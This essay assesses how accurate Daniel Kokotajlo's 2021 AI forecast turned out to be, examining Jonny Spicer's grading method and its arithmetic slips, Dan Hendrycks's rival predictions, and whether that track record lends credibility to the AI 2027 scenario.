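The most systematic grading is Jonny Spicer's *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, posted on LessWrong on 24 February 2025. Spicer listed everything he could reasonably treat as a prediction in the chapters for 2022, 2023 and 2024. For 2022 he found nine predictions and marked seven right, one partly right and one wrong.

He used a method from a report by the research group Arb on how well past futurists had done. Each prediction gets a correctness score of 0 if it is clearly wrong, 1 if it is ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 if it is clearly right. It also gets a difficulty score:

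1. It was already generally known.
2. It was the consensus among experts.
3. It was speculative but followed a trend.
4. It went beyond the trend or was oddly detailed.
5. It was prescient, with no trend to go on.

Spicer multiplies the two scores and calls the result "smartness". This rewards risk, because a correct prediction earns 2 points at the lowest difficulty and 10 at the highest, while a wrong one earns nothing at any difficulty. A forecaster who made only the hardest predictions and got one in five right would score as well, on average, as one who made only the easiest and got them all right.

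Spicer's totals contain some mistakes. The table shows his marks, with a mean correctness score worked out for each year.

| | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Total | Mean correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 1.13 |
| Actual sum | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 1.34 |
| Spicer's published figures | 19 | 8 | 6 | 35 | 1.43 |

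Spicer's published columns add up to 33 predictions, a number he also mentions elsewhere in the post. Neither that count nor his overall total of 35 gives his mean of 1.43. The marks come to 47 points for 35 predictions, a mean of 1.34, or 46 points for 33, a mean of 1.39. A mean of 1.43 would require 50 points from 35 predictions. He changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, a forecaster, so he may have calculated the mean from a different set of marks. One reader noticed the two wrong column totals but mistakenly changed the overall total from the correct 35 to 37.

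These slips are small and don't affect the grades for 2022. A bigger problem is that Spicer spent only about an hour on the grading, or less than two minutes per prediction, which is hardly enough time to find out what four companies had trained by the end of 2022. He relied mostly on intuition and occasionally did a quick search.

He kept the individual marks in a separate spreadsheet and doesn't identify in the post which 2022 prediction he marked wrong. He does say there that every prediction he marked wrong had a difficulty of at least 3. Both the multimodal claim and the claim that the models of 2022 would make GPT-3 look like GPT-1 could fit that description.

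Even the count of nine predictions depends on the grader. Spicer also had o3-mini, an OpenAI model, search the text for predictions, and it found two about 2022 that he had missed: that the chatbot market would grow by more than 30 per cent a year, and that campaigns against vaccine hesitancy would be the first major use of AI persuasion. The model's correctness scores differed from his by 0.75 on average, a large gap on a two-point scale. But the model had no web access, so the gap is weak evidence against his marks.

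Spicer thought Kokotajlo had generally been too cautious about what AI would be able to do. That seems to conflict with the commenter of November 2022, who thought he had predicted advances too early. Both could be right, since Spicer was also looking at 2023 and 2024. Kokotajlo could have expected too much of 2022 and too little of the years after it.

### Alexander's praise and Collier's interview

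In *Introducing AI 2027*, published in April 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right," then listed three exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in 2024 as predicted; AI mastered Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025; and the predicted rise in AI propaganda did not appear.

Two of these exceptions are events that happened sooner than Kokotajlo expected. None concerns multimodal models, though a full list would have included the lack of one from Meta.

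Alexander was hardly a neutral judge, since he was introducing a scenario he had helped write and publicise. Lifland, whom Spicer consulted, belonged to the same team. Alexander also wrote that Kokotajlo's post came two years before ChatGPT, which overstates the gap by about eight months. But he reports that working at OpenAI limited how freely Kokotajlo could speculate in public when reviewing his own forecast. We can therefore infer little about what Kokotajlo knew from his silence about unreleased models at the end of 2022.

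Collier called the predictions "frighteningly accurate" when she interviewed Kokotajlo in 2026, but they spent almost no time on 2022. Kokotajlo said that in the 2022 chapter he introduced bureaucracies, which he considers an early description of today's agent software, and then he moved on to 2023. Neither mentioned the multimodal claim.

Kokotajlo did concede other mistakes, saying he had expected too much AI propaganda, too many new chip factories and too large a role for video games in training. He said his predictions about factories were "insufficiently quantitative to really judge". "GPT-3 is finally obsolete" is arguably also too imprecise to judge.

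### How the method changes the grade

The grade for Kokotajlo's sentence about multimodal transformers can depend a lot on the grading method. By the fairest count, DeepMind and OpenAI each had a giant multimodal transformer by the end of 2022, and Google and Meta did not. The table grades the sentence on Spicer's correctness scale, first as one claim about all four companies and then as four separate claims. It also shows the grades with the deadline extended by a year.

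| Deadline | DeepMind | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Grade as one claim | Average of four claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| End of 2023 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

Google's points in the second row come from PaLM-E. Meta still had no qualifying model at the end of 2023, so the extra year doesn't raise the grade if the sentence counts as one claim.

Accounting for difficulty widens the range further. If each claim has a difficulty of 4 because it is oddly detailed, the sentence's smartness score is 0 when graded as one claim, 4 as four claims, and 6 as four claims with an extra year. A sentence that was wrong about half the companies can therefore score either 0 or more than Spicer's average for the whole story, which was 3.37.

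The choice also affects the grade for the year. If Spicer marked the sentence as a single correct prediction, changing that mark to 0 would lower his mean for 2022 from 1.67 to 1.44. Splitting the sentence into four claims would lower the mean slightly further, to 1.42. The sentence would then count as half right rather than wrong, but it would make up four of the twelve predictions instead of one of nine.

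The most informative method is to grade the forecast as four claims, one per company, and keep the original deadline. Kokotajlo did write "all", so a grade of 0 is defensible, but he would get the same grade whether he was right about two companies or none. Allowing an extra year is too generous, because readers praise him largely for his timing.

### Hendrycks's rival list

To put Kokotajlo's scores in context, Spicer compared them with those Arb gave the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who averaged 0.82 for correctness and 2.50 for smartness. Spicer admitted that the comparison was unfair, because Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average.

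Dan Hendrycks's list makes a better comparison, because it also dates from August 2021 and covers the same years. He made three main predictions for 2022:

- **Several alternatives to OpenAI's Codex would be available.** This was right. Salesforce released CodeGen that year, and Amazon opened a preview of CodeWhisperer.
- **Research models would start using tools such as web browsers and terminals.** This was also right, if slightly late. OpenAI had published WebGPT, which searched the web through a text browser, in December 2021, and the start-up Adept showed a model operating a browser in September 2022.
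- **It would be obvious that training large models made financial sense.** This is too vague to grade with confidence, because he didn't say to whom it would be obvious.

Hendrycks probably did better than Kokotajlo on 2022, but he also took fewer risks. He named no companies that would build new models and gave no model sizes for that year. He spent half an hour on his list and offered it mostly for fun, so it isn't detailed enough to meet Kokotajlo's challenge to his critics.

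Kokotajlo replied that models would learn to understand video more easily than Hendrycks thought. Hendrycks's caution looks more accurate for 2022, since DeepMind was the only one of the four companies known to have trained a giant model on video. Hendrycks also made the bold and easily checked prediction that in 2023 models would be accurate enough to pass the multistate bar exam for American lawyers. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam.

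### Does the record make AI 2027 more believable?

People care about these grades partly because of *AI 2027*. In that scenario, AI agents become good enough at programming in 2027 to speed up AI research itself, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. Many readers find this hard to believe, and Kokotajlo's record is one reason to take it seriously. The argument goes like this:

1. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast was accurate.
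2. It was accurate because he is good at forecasting AI, and not because the forecast was easy or he was lucky.
3. The same skill applies to the events in *AI 2027*.
4. Therefore, *AI 2027* deserves more trust than a similar story by someone without his record.

Some of the forecast's apparent accuracy may come from loose wording, which is easy to mark as correct once the reader knows what happened. The grade for the two sentences about 2022, for example, depends on what "obsolete" and "have" mean. But some of Kokotajlo's other predictions were precise. He wrote that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which Spicer considered one of his most impressive predictions. A reader pointed out that xAI had used a similar amount, about 3 × 10²⁵, to train Grok-2 in 2024.

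Some of the praise comes from Kokotajlo and his colleagues, which is a good reason to give Alexander's verdict little weight. But Kokotajlo has also admitted mistakes that Alexander left out, including his overestimate of the public models of December 2022. There is no sign that Spicer, who gave the forecast high marks, was part of Kokotajlo's team.

It is harder to tell whether the forecast was easy. Thane (2025), a LessWrong user, asked Kokotajlo whether he was unusually good at predicting or had just been looking at the right things when few others were. Kokotajlo recalled that people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI had told him in 2021 that the post seemed "about right". If so, much of the forecast was close to common opinion among insiders and would rate only a 2 for difficulty on Spicer's scale.

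Spicer's own scores suggest something similar. Dividing his average smartness of 3.37 by his average correctness of 1.43 gives 2.4. This is the average difficulty of the predictions that earned points, with fully correct ones counting double, and it falls between expert consensus and "speculative but on trend". The same calculation gives about 3 for Asimov.

Kokotajlo replied that the best way to make unusually good forecasts is to pay attention to the right things early and then make fairly simple extrapolations. This is a good answer for 2021, when few people were doing so, and the blog Planned Obsolescence concluded that language models' progress in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts. The agreement of a handful of acquaintances is also weak evidence of a consensus, especially since he was recalling their reactions almost four years later.

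But his answer makes the record less useful for judging *AI 2027*. If his advantage came from studying what others were ignoring, it should have shrunk by 2025, when far more people were following AI closely. Thane found the new scenario "very… ordinary" compared with the old one, and thought it reflected the default view in well-informed circles. Kokotajlo guessed that about two-thirds of the difference came from how much Thane had learned since 2021, and the rest from the new scenario being more cautious.

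Luck is the other possible explanation for his success. Kokotajlo told Collier that he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years". One story is a small sample, even if it contains dozens of predictions, because many of them depend on the same trends.

Kokotajlo also entered a contest to forecast AI progress in 2025. He came 41st out of 413 entrants, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Among the 138 who entered before the AI model o3 appeared, and so had less information, he came eighth. His own organisation reported these results, but unlike the 2021 post, the contest had set questions and many rivals to compare him with. The results suggest that he is a good forecaster, though far from the only one. One of his worst results was on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, where he predicted faster progress than occurred. This mistake matters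 because *AI 2027* depends on AI getting better at research.

The claim that Kokotajlo's skill carries over to *AI 2027* is the weakest part of the argument. In 2021 he was mostly extending trends in ordinary AI development. *AI 2027* does that for about two years, but then AI starts to accelerate its own development, and there is no track record of that to extend. Kokotajlo acknowledged to Thane that the new scenario felt more speculative to him than the old one had when he wrote it. He also pointed out to Collier that *AI 2027* covers less time but more technological change.

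The scenario's writers didn't treat its dates as firm either. By the time they published it, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the start of rapid self-improvement had moved from 2027 to 2028, and other members of the team expected it later. Alexander put the story at roughly the 80th percentile for speed. So even complete trust in Kokotajlo's record would be no reason to expect events to follow the published timetable.

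When Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his record should persuade her to believe him, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." That is reasonable, since his record is a good reason to examine the arguments in *AI 2027* carefully but can't replace evidence that AI research will speed up as the scenario describes. In his reply to Thane, he said it would be a huge achievement if *AI 2027* looked as accurate in 2029 as his first forecast did in 2025.
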